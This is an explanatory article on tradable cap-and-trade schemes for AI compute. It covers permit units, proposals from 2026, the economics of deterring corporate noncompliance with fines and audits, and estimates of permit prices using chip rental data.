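# Penalties and permit prices in a tradable cap on AI compute: when developers comply

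## What a tradable compute cap is

A tradable compute cap is a legal limit on the total computing power, or compute, that AI developers may use in a period, combined with a market in permits to use it. Compute here means the work of the specialised chips that train AI models and run them for users. A regulator sets the total and issues permits that add up to it, and developers buy and sell the permits among themselves. Economists call this cap-and-trade. Governments have used it mostly to limit air pollution, and the best-known example is the European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005. No government appears to have applied it to compute, but there are proposals to do so, several of them from 2026. Much of their promise depends on the penalty for a developer that runs more chips than its permits cover.

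### A year under the cap

The regulator first chooses the total amount of compute to allow. Suppose a country's developers ran 1.25 million H100-equivalents last year. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and an H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, whichever chips supply it.) The regulator caps this year's total at 1 million and creates 1 million permits, each good for one H100-equivalent for one year. If it had set the cap at 1.5 million, the cap might not have constrained anyone, and permits would have cost almost nothing. Joel Christoph describes a similar case in Europe in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026). Regulators issued too many carbon permits, the price crashed, and the scheme recovered only after they tightened the cap.

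The permits then have to reach developers. An auction does this and raises money. Free allocation is easier on the companies, and the carbon markets of the EU, China, California and South Korea all rely on it at least in part. The reason, as Bornstein and Bedi explain in *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), is a fear that companies facing the full bill would move somewhere laxer. The simplest formula gives each company a fraction of what it used before:

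A = γH

where A is the number of permits, H is past use and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.8, an invented developer that ran 100,000 H100-equivalents last year receives 80,000 permits. Most existing schemes prefer a formula that rewards efficiency:

A = O × B × C

Here O is the company's output (tonnes of steel, for example), B is a benchmark for pollution per tonne, and C is a correction the regulator can raise or lower for a particular company. A steelmaker that pollutes less per tonne than the benchmark has permits left over.

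Once trading starts, the hypothetical developer, which wants to keep all 100,000 chips running, is 20,000 permits short. It must either switch off chips or buy permits from someone who values them less. The permit price adds to the cost of chips and electricity. It matters even to a developer that got its permits free, because using a permit means giving up the money from selling it. Allocating free permits by current output weakens this effect, since running more chips this year brings more free permits later. Most carbon markets let companies save unused permits for future years.

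At the end of the year, each developer reports the compute it used and surrenders one permit to the regulator for every unit. Auditors check the reports. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that existing AI rules rely on self-reporting, and that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

### What a permit counts

A carbon permit covers a tonne of carbon dioxide, but compute has no equally obvious unit. The choice of unit determines what an auditor has to inspect.

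Lawmakers who write rules about compute have mostly counted operations, the individual additions and multiplications that a chip performs. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) shows that people disagree about what to include in the count, such as failed experiments, data preparation, or the training of a second model whose answers are used to train the first. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported direct development costs of under $6 million for its V3 model, but this left out the cost of R1, the stronger model from which V3 had learned. The paper proposes counting everything a developer spends on a project, with a short list of exemptions, and requiring an itemised report that an auditor can check line by line.

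Their worry is about rules that apply to one model at a time. A cap on all of a developer's compute avoids much of it, because nobody needs to decide which model an operation belonged to. But if the cap covers only training or only everyday use, someone must decide which of the two each operation was for.

A permit can instead cover a chip for a year, as in the invented country. The auditor then counts chips and doesn't need to know what they were doing. But an idle chip uses up a permit just as a busy one does. Chips also differ in power, so the law needs a conversion table, which is easy to get wrong. Bornstein and Bedi put an H100's maximum at 133.8 trillion operations a second and assume it achieves half of that, or about 2 × 10²¹ operations in a year. But Nvidia rates the chip's tensor cores, the circuits that do most AI arithmetic, at nearly 1,000 trillion operations a second. With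 that figure, the same chip-year comes to more than seven times as many operations. A regulator that issued permits in one unit and audited in the other would have to settle the conversion in the law or fight about it afterwards.

If the regulator counts chips as factories build them, it has few companies to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, that only three firms make the fast memory AI chips need, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines. But production permits limit only additions to the stock of chips. Chips that already exist when the scheme begins need no permit to keep running, so the regulator has to get their owners to declare them separately.

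Bornstein and Bedi use another unit for permits, megawatts of electrical power. The number of operations a company may perform is then F = A/E, where A is its power allowance and E is the power each operation takes. A more efficient company gets more computing from the same allowance, as Bornstein and Bedi intend. A power cap is less suited to limiting computing itself, because every gain in chip efficiency would loosen it.

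### Three proposals from 2026

Christoph, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, would cap only high-stakes training runs. The regulator would define these by how much compute they use and by other signs of capability, and would cap their total compute. Christoph's own addition is a risk weight. Independent evaluators would rate a developer's safeguards, and the rating would scale the number of permits the developer needs. With invented weights of 0.8 for a careful developer and 1.5 for a careless one, a run that uses 10,000 units of compute would require 8,000 permits from the first and 15,000 from the second.

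Christoph would have regulators audit at random and raise the penalty for repeated or more serious offences. The aim is "to make compliance cheaper than evasion", but he gives no audit rate or penalty amount. His risk weights make this aim harder to reach, because the careless developer in the example saves one and a half permits on each unit it leaves uncovered, while the careful one saves less than one. A flat fine just large enough to deter the careful developer would therefore be too small to deter the careless one, which the regulator has more reason to worry about.

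Bornstein and Bedi instead cap inference, the running of finished models for customers, and leave training uncapped. They fear that a blanket cap would be harsh and unrealistic and would damage frontier research. They also argue that companies earn their revenue from inference and that it produces a disproportionate share of AI's emissions. They mainly want to reduce emissions and give smaller companies a chance. A reader worried about dangerous new models would rather cap training, which is what produces them. A cap on either one alone forces an auditor to tell training from inference, which often run on the same chips.

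Their paper includes a small model of how a company responds. A company that uses x operations has an error rate that shrinks as 1/xᵏ, and it pays a for each operation. It does best with

x* = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

If permits trade at a price b per operation, the best choice becomes

x* = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

which is always smaller. With k = 1 and a permit price half as large as the running cost, use falls by about 18 percent. So the permit price works like any other cost. But the model contains a constraint that a company's use, plus the permits it sells, can never exceed its allowance. Cheating is impossible by assumption. In the text, a company that goes over its allowance is "harshly penalized and taxed", and the proposal attaches no sum to the phrase and no system of audits.

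The allocation rule leaves a second gap. Bornstein and Bedi allocate free permits by the output formula and define output as the number of operations each company performs. If every company doubles its operations, the number of free permits roughly doubles too, until the regulator tightens the benchmark. To keep the total fixed, the regulator would have to scale down every company's allocation.

The largest of the three schemes is in the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, which Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and four colleagues published in July 2026 as part of their scenario *AI 2040*. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow the race towards superintelligence, and the countries in the deal later confine AI-run industry to monitored zones and cap production of compute and robots. Permits to build either go to the highest bidder and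 can then be traded freely, according to a passage quoted in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026). The cap still lets production quadruple every year, and a review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, gives the American limit for 2032 as 5 billion H100-equivalents and 80 million robots.

Growiec and his co-authors think a permit is harder to dodge than a tax on existing machines, especially in closely watched zones, because a company must buy it before building anything. In the plan described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, inspectors from both countries would also follow chips from the factory to licensed data centres. Each government would discipline its own companies while the others observed, and if the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the other's newer data centres. That last sanction applies to states, and the passage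 as Growiec and his co-authors quote it mentions no fine for a company that builds without a permit. A critical review, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, complains that the plan covers in great detail how to make compute visible and how to destroy it, but has almost nothing on how governments would permit or forbid a particular use.

### Caps and thresholds

Governments already regulate AI by compute, but they do it with thresholds. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) describes how the United States and the European Union each set an amount of training compute above which a developer must report to the authorities, test its model and monitor incidents. The United States has since withdrawn its 2023 order and a 2025 export rule that used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but the European threshold is still in force.

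A threshold imposes duties, such as reporting, on large training runs, but it does not limit the total compute developers use. A cap does, so once all the permits are held, another developer can train only with permits that someone else has given up. The two can work together, as in Christoph's scheme, where a threshold determines which runs need permits and the cap limits the total compute of those runs.

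Limited evidence suggests that nobody has gone beyond proposing a tradable compute cap. *LLM Harms* (2025) describes cap-and-trade for operations as an idea that needs pilot projects. The closest practical example it mentions is a reported British trial of a register for large training runs, which counts compute but does not limit it. Caps are unusual even among proposals. Of the eight plans for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two include a cap on chip production. Predictions of how developers would behave under a tradable compute cap therefore have to rely on theory and on evidence from other markets, such as those for pollution permits and import quotas.

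### Two ways to break the cap

Suppose the invented developer buys no permits and switches off no compute. Its legal holdings, the compute its permits cover, are 80,000 H100-equivalents, but its actual compute is 100,000. The difference of 20,000 is uncovered compute, which the developer can deal with in two ways.

The developer can admit the shortage by reporting all 100,000 and surrendering 80,000 permits. The regulator then learns of the breach from the developer's own filing and doesn't have to detect it. Compliance depends only on the size of the penalty and whether the regulator collects it.

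Or the developer can report only 80,000 and surrender 80,000 permits, so its books balance. It then pays a penalty only if somebody finds the other 20,000, so the chance of discovery matters as much as the fine. A fine of twice the permit price is enough to deter an admitted shortage, but it won't deter unreported compute unless the regulator catches at least half of it. Raising the penalty only for admitted shortages could backfire by giving a developer that would have reported its shortage a reason to hide it.

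On any trading day, the developer can look up the price of the 20,000 permits it is missing. The cost of going without them is harder to know, because it depends on a penalty the developer may never have to pay. When is buying a permit cheaper than going without?

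## Working out whether evasion pays for one developer

Buying a permit is cheaper than going without if it costs less than the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose a permit in the invented country costs $4,000, a price that depends on how tight the cap is. Suppose also that the regulator finds and penalises a quarter of all unreported compute, a share that depends on its inspectors. A fine of $10,000 a unit then costs an evader $2,500 on average, so every H100-equivalent it runs without a permit leaves it $1,500 better off. The gain disappears when the fine reaches $16,000:

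penalty per unit ≥ permit price / detection probability = $4,000 / 0.25 = $16,000

At exactly $16,000 the developer has no money reason to prefer either course, so a regulator would want to go somewhat higher.

This calculation covers one unit of compute, with a fine that is the same for every unit. A real developer decides how many chips to run, how many permits to buy and how much compute to run without permits. The fine per unit may also change with the size of the violation. Economists worked out the general case for pollution permits, mostly in the 1990s, and their mathematics applies to compute almost unchanged.

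### How much to leave uncovered

Let e be the developer's actual compute and l the number of permits it holds when the year ends. B(e) is what the compute earns after the developer has paid for chips and electricity. Each extra unit earns less than the one before, because the developer gives its first chips the most profitable work. The penalty for leaving e − l units uncovered is f(e − l), and π is the detection probability. The developer chooses e and l to make this as large as possible:

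B(e) − p·l − π·f(e − l)

*Enforcing Transferable Emission Permit Systems*, a set of notes on the theory, solves the same problem for a polluter. The notes assume that a polluter with no violation pays no fine, and that each additional unit emitted without a permit raises the fine by more than the one before.

The problem gets much easier after a substitution that Murphy and Stranlund (2005), in *A Laboratory Investigation of Compliance Behavior under Tradable Emissions Rights*, also use. Write v for the violation, e − l, and replace l with e − v. The developer's profit becomes

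[B(e) − p·e] + [p·v − π·f(v)]

The first bracket is the profit the developer would earn if it bought a permit for every unit of compute it runs. The second is the profit that evasion adds, which is the money saved on permits minus the expected penalty. Compute appears only in the first bracket and the violation only in the second, so the developer can choose how much compute to run separately from how much to evade.

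Evasion first. One more uncovered unit saves the developer p. It also adds π·f′(v) to the expected penalty, where f′(v) is the marginal penalty, the amount by which that one unit raises the fine. If the very first uncovered unit doesn't pay, no later unit pays either, because the marginal penalty only goes up. So the developer complies fully when

p ≤ π·f′(0)

Malik (1990), in *Markets for Pollution Control when Firms Are Noncompliant*, showed that a company will violate if its expected fine for the first unit of violation is below the permit price. Stranlund and Dhanda (1999), in *Endogenous Monitoring and Enforcement of a Transferable Emissions Permit System*, proved that if the marginal penalty rises steadily, a company will comply whenever that expected fine is at least as high as the permit price.

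If the first unit does pay, the developer carries on until the next one would cost as much as it saves:

p = π·f′(e − l)

For example, suppose the marginal penalty starts at $12,000 and rises by 40 cents with each uncovered unit. The expected penalty for the first unit is $3,000, which is less than the $4,000 permit price, so the developer evades. By the 10,000th unit, the marginal penalty has risen to $16,000 and the expected penalty to $4,000, so the developer stops evading there. It has saved $40 million on permits and expects to pay $35 million in fines, for an expected gain of $5 million.

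The stopping point exists only because the marginal penalty rises. Under a flat fine, a developer that gains from leaving one unit uncovered gains from leaving them all uncovered, and it would also sell any permits it already held. Under a falling marginal penalty, checking only the first unit can give the wrong answer. Suppose the law fines $20,000 a unit for the first 10,000 uncovered units and $8,000 a unit after that. Leaving just one unit uncovered loses money on average, because the expected fine is $5,000 and a permit costs $4,000. But the expected fine on each unit after the first 10,000 is only $2,000, so a violation of more than 15,000 units saves money overall. A developer with 100,000 chips would save $170 million on average by holding no permits.

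Keeler (1990), in *Marketable Pollution Permits with Incomplete Enforcement*, found that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used something close to a falling penalty, where each additional unit of violation adds less to the fine than the one before. Part of the EPA's fine equalled the violator's economic gain, and under a fixed limit the first units over the limit are worth the most to the violator. A legal maximum on the total fine has the same effect more abruptly, because once a developer's violation is large enough to reach the maximum, further violation adds nothing to the fine.

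That leaves the first bracket. The developer adds chips until the last one earns what its permit costs, so B′(e) = p. Suppose the invented developer's 80,000th chip earns $9,000 a year and its 100,000th earns $4,000, with earnings falling steadily in between. It runs all 100,000 chips when permits cost $4,000, and would switch off 4,000 of them if the price rose to $5,000.

### Quotas, permits and free permits

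Being able to buy a permit can lower a developer's gain from evading. Suppose the regulator gave the same developer a fixed quota of 80,000 units and banned trading. Its next chip would earn $9,000, but the developer could use it only by breaking the quota, so evading would be worth $9,000. At a detection probability of 25 percent, the fine would have to reach $36,000 to deter it. If permits are for sale at $4,000, the developer can buy one and earn the same $9,000 legally. Evading then saves only the $4,000 permit price, so a fine of $16,000 is enough.

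Under a quota, the incentive to cheat also differs between developers. A $4,000 fine is enough to deter a company whose next chip would earn only $1,000. Murphy and Stranlund derive formally that, under fixed limits, companies with costlier pollution cuts or stricter limits have more reason to cheat. They cite a study of pulp and paper manufacturers by Gray and Shadbegian that strongly supports this. Under tradable permits, the condition p ≤ π·f′(0) contains no company-specific terms, so evasion pays for either all or none of the companies that face the same penalty and the same audits.

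This uniformity can work against the regulator. Keeler compared quotas and tradable permits under the same penalties and found that with a flat fine, trading never increases the number of violators and always reduces pollution. In the compute example, a developer facing a $16,000 fine under a quota runs 100,000 chips, 20,000 of them illegally. Under trading, it can run all 100,000 legally by buying permits from companies that use less. With rising marginal penalties, however, every company violates under trading if the permit price exceeds the expected penalty for the first unit, including companies that would have complied with a quota.

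The historical record fits the theory but is limited evidence for it. Keeler reports a federal study from the late 1970s in which 65 percent of the sample broke fixed air-pollution limits at some point. Stranlund and Dhanda found that companies in the American sulphur dioxide market, which opened in 1995, complied perfectly in each of its first three years. But Murphy and Stranlund point out that the market's designers built its enforcement to produce very high compliance, so the improvement can't be attributed to trading alone.

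In the theory, free permits don't change a developer's incentive to evade, even though they leave it with fewer permits to buy. If l₀ is the number of free permits, the developer's bill is p·(l − l₀) instead of p·l, and the free permits are worth a fixed p·l₀ whatever it does. Suppose the invented developer had received all 100,000 permits free. It could surrender them and comply, or it could sell 20,000 of them for $80 million and run the corresponding chips without permits. As before, it complies if the expected penalty is at least $4,000 a unit.

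A developer with enough free permits to cover its compute can still gain from cheating if it can sell the permits it avoids using. If permits can't be resold, they work as a quota, and a developer with enough of them has no reason to cheat. People may also treat permits they own differently from permits they have yet to buy. In Murphy and Stranlund's laboratory market, participants who were predicted to buy permits violated more than those who were predicted to sell them.

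### Which developers to audit

Two results in Stranlund and Dhanda's paper suggest that, under tradable permits, a regulator wastes inspectors' time by focusing on the companies that want the most compute. That focus would be sensible under a quota without trading.

One is that a company's pollution depends on the permit price and on its own costs, but not directly on how hard the regulator enforces. Malik had already shown this for random audits, and Stranlund and Dhanda extended it to the effort that goes into punishing violations. In compute terms, a developer that evades runs exactly as many chips as an honest one with the same business, because both stop where the last chip earns the permit price. If the regulator audits the evader more often, it buys more permits and switches nothing off. (If many developers do this at once, the permit price rises and all of them cut back.)

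The other result is that the size of a company's violation doesn't depend on its costs. This was new, and Stranlund and Dhanda call it surprising. If better software makes every chip earn $1,000 more, the developer with 10,000 uncovered units now wants 104,000 chips. It could leave the extra 4,000 uncovered, but each would carry an expected penalty above $4,000, so it buys 4,000 more permits and its violation stays at 10,000. A developer can shrink its violation by buying a permit or switching off a chip, and it has already adjusted its number of chips until both cost the permit price p, which is the same for everyone.

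If one developer evades more than another, then, the regulator should look for a difference in how it audits or punishes them. The cheapest way to get full compliance is to audit everyone at the same rate, π = p/f′(0). With permits at $4,000 and a marginal penalty that starts at $20,000, that rate is one in five. This assumes that an audit always exposes a violation. If inspectors miss some, they have to audit more often to reach the same π. The regulator can see the permit price in the market and doesn't need to know how much any developer values compute, which developers would have good reason to misstate. Keeler had hoped that trades would reveal which companies had high costs and so help the regulator decide whom to audit. If Stranlund and Dhanda are right, that information would be accurate but wouldn't help with that decision.

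The results rest on several assumptions, and some of them look doubtful for AI. Take the assumption that audits are random. Malik lets the chance of an audit depend on what the company does, and for a company that goes by averages his condition becomes

B′(e) = p + (∂π/∂e + ∂π/∂l)·f(e − l)

The new term is the change in the audit probability when the company adds one unit of compute and one permit together, multiplied by the whole fine. It is zero if the probability is constant or depends only on the size of the violation, but not if bigger data centres are more likely to be audited. Suppose each extra 1,000 units raise the chance of an audit by a tenth of a percentage point, and the developer faces a $140 million fine. Every unit, whether or not a permit covers it, then adds about $140 to its expected penalties. An evader would therefore run slightly less compute than an honest developer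 at the same permit price, so the choice of how much compute to run is no longer independent of evasion.

Stranlund and Dhanda also assume that penalties and audit costs are the same for everyone. Where courts in one region are more lenient, or some companies are harder to inspect, the regulator should treat developers differently, and it has to forecast the permit price to know by how much. Christoph's proposed risk weights would create such differences by design. With permits at $4,000 and a flat fine of $16,000 per uncovered unit, the regulator would have to catch 37.5 percent of the careless developer's uncovered compute, given its invented weight of 1.5, but only 20 percent of the careful developer's, given its weight of 0.8. The law can avoid this by fining developers for each missing permit instead of each uncovered unit. The careless developer then pays 1.5 fines per unit, and the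 same audit rate works for both.

The most doubtful assumption is that no single company can move the permit price. Malik thought that markets with few participants would be the rule, and Christoph describes frontier AI as concentrated in a handful of firms. Suppose each permit the invented developer buys raises the price by five cents. Its last permit then costs it $5,000, which is $4,000 for the permit itself plus five cents more on each of the 20,000 it is buying. The smallest fine that would make it comply rises from $16,000 to $20,000. The effect is reversed for a large seller. Each permit it keeps for its own chips raises the price of those it sells, so complying costs it less than $4,000 per permit.

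A regulator would therefore want to watch large buyers more closely than small companies, and large sellers less closely. Chavez and Stranlund (2003), in *Enforcing Transferable Permit Systems in the Presence of Market Power*, conclude that enforcement is harder to design when one company dominates the market than when the market is competitive. They also find that economist Robert Hahn's earlier proposal, to give such a company exactly the permits it will use so that it never trades, generally fails once enforcement costs are counted. Brokers' fees also raise the cost of complying for buyers and lower it for sellers, though less than market power does. With a fee of $200 on each side, complying costs a buyer $4,200 a unit and a seller $3,800.

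### Secrecy and the cost of evading

The condition so far compares a permit with a fine. Evading may bring a developer other costs, and it may also bring benefits that have nothing to do with saving on permits. A fuller version is

p + s ≤ π·φ + c

Here φ is the penalty per uncovered unit, c is the extra cost of running a unit uncovered, and s is what the developer gains per unit from keeping its compute secret, averaged over the cases where it is caught and where it isn't. The smallest penalty that deters evasion is therefore φ = (p + s − c)/π.

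Suppose evasion costs the invented developer $1,000 a unit, whether or not anyone finds out. The expected fine then has to cover only the remaining $3,000, so at a detection probability of 25 percent, a fine of $12,000 is enough. A regulator should be careful about relying on this, because Malik's doctoral thesis, *Noncompliance and the economic theory of pollution control*, treats the penalty as something a company can reduce by spending money, for instance on litigation. A developer pays lawyers only if it expects them to save it more than they charge, so a large legal budget goes with a smaller expected penalty. Adding that budget to the evasion cost c without lowering the expected penalty π·φ would make evasion look less attractive than it is.

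The regulator can count on costs that an evader cannot avoid, such as the loss of future free permits, which many schemes allocate based on past reported compute. If next year's allocation is 80 percent of this year's reported compute and the permit price stays the same, each unit a developer hides costs it $3,200 in future permits. The smallest fine sufficient to deter evasion then drops to $3,200. But the rule also weakens the incentive to run fewer chips.

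The value of secrecy, by contrast, makes evasion more attractive. Rivals who can see that a company has bought 20,000 permits learn something about its plans, and Malik presumes that permit holdings would be public. If hiding a unit from competitors is worth $2,000, the developer would evade even when the expected fine equals the permit price. The invented figures below give the smallest fine per unit that would deter evasion when permits cost $4,000.

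| What the developer weighs | 10% detection | 25% detection | 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit price only | $40,000 | $16,000 | $8,000 |
| Evasion also costs $1,000 | $30,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| Evasion costs $1,000 and secrecy is worth $2,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |

When the chance of detection is 25 percent, each dollar a developer gains from secrecy (s) adds four dollars to the fine needed to deter evasion. It may be much cheaper to reduce s by keeping the permit register confidential, so that the regulator can see each developer's holdings but competitors can't.

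### Caution, races and empty markets

The analysis so far assumes that the developer is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome. Stranlund (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Compliance in Markets for Pollution Control*, shows that a risk-averse developer needs just as large a fine to comply. The decision to comply depends on the first uncovered unit, where the sum at stake is so small relative to profits that even a risk-averse developer goes by the average. Risk aversion affects only how much a developer evades. An evader adds uncovered units until p = π·f′(v)·R, where R is 1 for a risk-neutral developer and greater than 1 for a risk-averse one, so the risk-averse developer stops sooner.

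Risk aversion can also restore a reason to target audits. If managers become more willing to take risks as profits grow, the more profitable companies and those with more free permits will commit larger violations. Stranlund doubts that a regulator could ever learn enough about individual managers to target audits on this basis.

His result depends on a fine that starts near zero and grows with the violation. If a developer could lose its operating licence for any violation, even the first uncovered unit is a large gamble, which a cautious company will refuse but a risk-neutral one might take. The analysis also leaves out managers who like risk. This is a serious gap for AI because a company that is losing a race and expects second place to be worth little may have good reason to gamble.

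People often say that no fine could deter a developer in a race towards a decisive lead. As long as permits are for sale, this is less obvious than it sounds. A racing developer might value another unit of compute at $100,000, but if a permit costs $4,000 then evading still saves it only $4,000. It can race legally. (Racing developers will of course bid up the price of permits, and then the fine has to rise with it.)

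A race weakens deterrence more by lowering the fine's expected cost to the developer. Suppose the developer thinks it has a 30 percent chance of winning, and that after winning it would be too rich or too powerful to care about a penalty. The fine then matters only in the other 70 percent of cases, so a $16,000 fine has an expected cost of $2,800 instead of $4,000, and the smallest sufficient fine rises to about $22,900. If the developer also expects to go bankrupt when it loses, the fine doesn't matter in either case, and raising it achieves nothing. The regulator would need something that takes effect before the race is over, such as an order to switch off the chips. Secrecy is also most valuable in a race, since a rival that sees a large permit purchase may speed up.

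A developer can race legally only if it can get permits in time. Malik raised this problem about pollution markets that run on periodic auctions. A company that runs short can't buy more permits until the next auction, so until then it faces a fixed limit equal to the permits it already holds. In that situation, the invented developer's gain from evading rises from $4,000 back to $9,000, and the fine needed to deter it rises from $16,000 to $36,000. For a developer in a race, the gain could be $100,000 a unit, which would take a fine of $400,000 to deter.

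Malik considered holding a special auction whenever the regulator catches a violator, which would make the scheme work much like an ordinary market. A compute regulator could also let developers trade continuously and keep the market open for some weeks after the year ends, until they must surrender their permits. A developer that starts an unplanned training run in November would then have until the spring to buy permits, as long as somebody is willing to sell.

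## Estimating the permit price a cap will produce

The fines in the invented example are all based on an assumed permit price of $4,000. A regulator that has to write a penalty into law before the market opens must estimate the price from the size of the cap, what developers would pay for compute, and what compute costs to supply.

### From the cap to a price

Suppose that everyone complies. (Evasion lowers the price, because a developer that runs chips without permits buys fewer permits.) Developers then bid for permits until the price equals what the last permitted unit of compute is worth to its user, minus the cost of running it. If V(E) is what developers would pay for one more unit when they are using E in total, and c is the yearly cost of the chips and power for that unit, a cap of Ē gives

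p = V(Ē) − c

or zero, if the cost is larger than the value.

The invented example now needs a bigger market, so suppose the country has joined its neighbours in a single scheme. Chips and power for one H100-equivalent cost $20,000 a year. The most valuable use of a unit is worth $30,000, and each further million units goes to uses worth $1,000 less. With E in millions, V is 30,000 − 1,000·E, and subtracting the cost gives the demand curve for permits:

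p = 10,000 − 1,000·E

Without a cap, developers would run 10 million units, because the next unit would earn less than it costs. A cap of 6 million units gives a permit price of $4,000, and a cap of 4 million gives $6,000.

A cap of 12 million would constrain nobody, so permits would cost nothing. A cap of 9 million can have the same result if chips are short. The curve gives a permit price of $1,000 at 9 million, but if manufacturers have supplied only 8 million chips, a million permits have no chip to go with them. Their holders would accept almost anything for them, so the price of every permit falls to about zero. Developers still compete for the chips. At 8 million units, the last chip is worth $2,000 more than its ordinary cost, so whoever sells or rents out the chips collects a $2,000 shortage premium on each.

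If the regulator then tightens the cap to just under 8 million, there are more chips than permits. Chip sellers lose their premium and the permit price rises from zero to $2,000. In practice the change would be more gradual, since chip supply responds to prices and rental contracts last for months. But a permit price near zero doesn't mean that a slightly tighter cap will have little effect on the price.

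A powerful chip maker could also capture some of the money that developers would otherwise spend on permits. Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI labs use for training (Westenberg 2026). If one company sold all the chips and nobody could buy used ones, it could respond to a cap of 6 million units by charging $4,000 a year more per chip. Developers would still run 6 million units, but permits would be worthless. Rival manufacturers and the used-chip market limit how much Nvidia could raise its prices, so the permit price would probably be lower than the curve implies, but above zero.

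### How quickly scarcity raises the price

When the cap in the example falls from 6 million to 4 million, the value of the last unit rises about 8 percent, from $24,000 to $26,000, but the permit price rises by half, from $4,000 to $6,000. The permit price is the difference between two much larger numbers, so a small percentage change in either one changes the price by a much larger percentage. Estimation errors have the same effect. An analyst who overestimates the value of compute by 10 percent at the 6 million cap would forecast a permit price of $6,400 instead of $4,000.

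The permit price depends just as much on how steep the demand curve is. If every million units removed raised the price by $2,000 instead of $1,000, the same cut would raise it from $4,000 to $8,000. If every million units raised it by only $500, it would reach $5,000. Demand is steep when developers have no good substitute for compute, and flat when they use a lot of it for work that is barely worth the cost.

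Bornstein and Bedi's model of a company's response to permits contains a demand curve, but they don't use it to find a price. They prove that permits reduce a company's use of compute at any positive permit price b, then set b to 0.01 per operation in some calculations and to the square root of the running cost a in others. When a is 0.01 and k, which measures how quickly more compute reduces errors, is 1, the first price cuts use by 29 percent and the second by 70 percent.

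In a real market, the number of permits determines their price. This model instead assumes a price, and a company's allowance affects only how many permits it buys or sells, not how much compute it uses. Suppose every company is like the one above, which would use 10 units if permits were free, and each receives 10 permits. None has to cut back, so permits should cost nothing. But at the assumed price of 0.01, each company cuts its use to about 7 units and offers about 3 permits for sale, and there are no buyers. The paper also finds that a company with a large enough allowance ends up better off under the scheme. This can be true of some companies but not of all of them together, because permit sales only move money between companies, and each company uses less compute than it would have chosen.

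What the model needs is a condition that companies sell exactly as many permits as they buy. If all companies are alike and would use E₀ in total without a cap, the permit price is then

b = a·[(E₀/Ē)^(k+1) − 1]

With the invented market's figures (10 million units without a cap, a cost of $20,000 and a cap of 6 million) and k = 1, a permit costs about $35,600, almost nine times the $4,000 from the straight-line curve. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), whom Bornstein and Bedi cite on the link between compute and performance, found an exponent of about 0.05 for training language models, which would give a permit price of about $14,200. These prices assume full compliance, since cheating is impossible in the model. Two curves that match at present use and cost can give very different prices under a cap, so a regulator would need evidence of how developers respond to higher compute prices before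 trusting either.

Even a good estimate would go out of date as demand grew, because growth in demand raises the permit price just as a tighter cap does. If developers come to want 50 percent more compute at every price, a cap of 6 million produces a permit price of $6,000, as a cap of 4 million did before.

Cheaper chips also raise the permit price. The cap fixes the amount of compute, so when chips get cheaper, developers compete for the same number of permits and can spend more on each. Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen by about 49 percent a year since 2023. At that rate, the same computing capacity costs about a third less each year. If chips account for $18,000 of the invented $20,000 cost, one year of this progress would raise the permit price from $4,000 to about $9,900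 under the same cap.

Better algorithms could move the permit price in either direction. Suppose new software does the same work with half the compute. If developers only want the same amount of work done, they need half as many chips, and permits get cheaper. But if cheaper AI attracts enough new uses, each unit of compute becomes more valuable, and permits get more expensive. The price rises only if a 1 percent fall in the cost of AI work increases demand for that work by more than 1 percent. In Bornstein and Bedi's formula, demand always increases by less than that, so better algorithms always lower the price.

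Westenberg argues that AI has so far done the opposite, like coal in the 19th century. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. As language models got cheaper, people began to use them for longer reasoning, checking other models' work, and agents that may call a model hundreds of times for one request. Westenberg pays much less per token (the unit of text AI companies charge for) than two years ago, but spends more each month. This is anecdotal, and demand would also have grown for other reasons. Still, I would not want a regulator to count on software progress to keep permits cheap.

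### What compute rents for in late 2026

There is no permit market for compute, but chips have rental prices, and a rental price is roughly what users will pay for one more unit at today's supply. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of actual H100 deals with the median of 36 advertised prices. Westenberg gives Amazon's price for reserved blocks of H100s, which rose 15 percent between August and October. Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, gives a transaction price for the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) covers two chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The yearly figures below assume the renter pays for every hour of the year.

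| Chip and measure | Per hour | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| H100, transaction index, mid-October | $2.74 | $24,000 |
| H100, median advertised price, mid-October | $3.53 | $30,900 |
| H100, Amazon reserved blocks, October | $5.97 | $52,300 |
| H200, transaction price, late 2026 | $6.53 | $57,200 |
| B200, implied price, 28 November | $9.52 | $83,400 |
| B300, implied price, 28 November | $10.85 | $95,000 |

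The two mid-October figures for the H100 are $6,900 a year apart, which is more than the whole permit price in the invented example. Users pay far more for an H200 than for an H100, but the two chips perform about as many operations a second, so a conversion table based on operations would require one permit for either. Users would therefore use their permits for H200s first and leave H100s idle. The permit price would then depend on what the better chips earn, and a forecast based on H100 rents would be too low.

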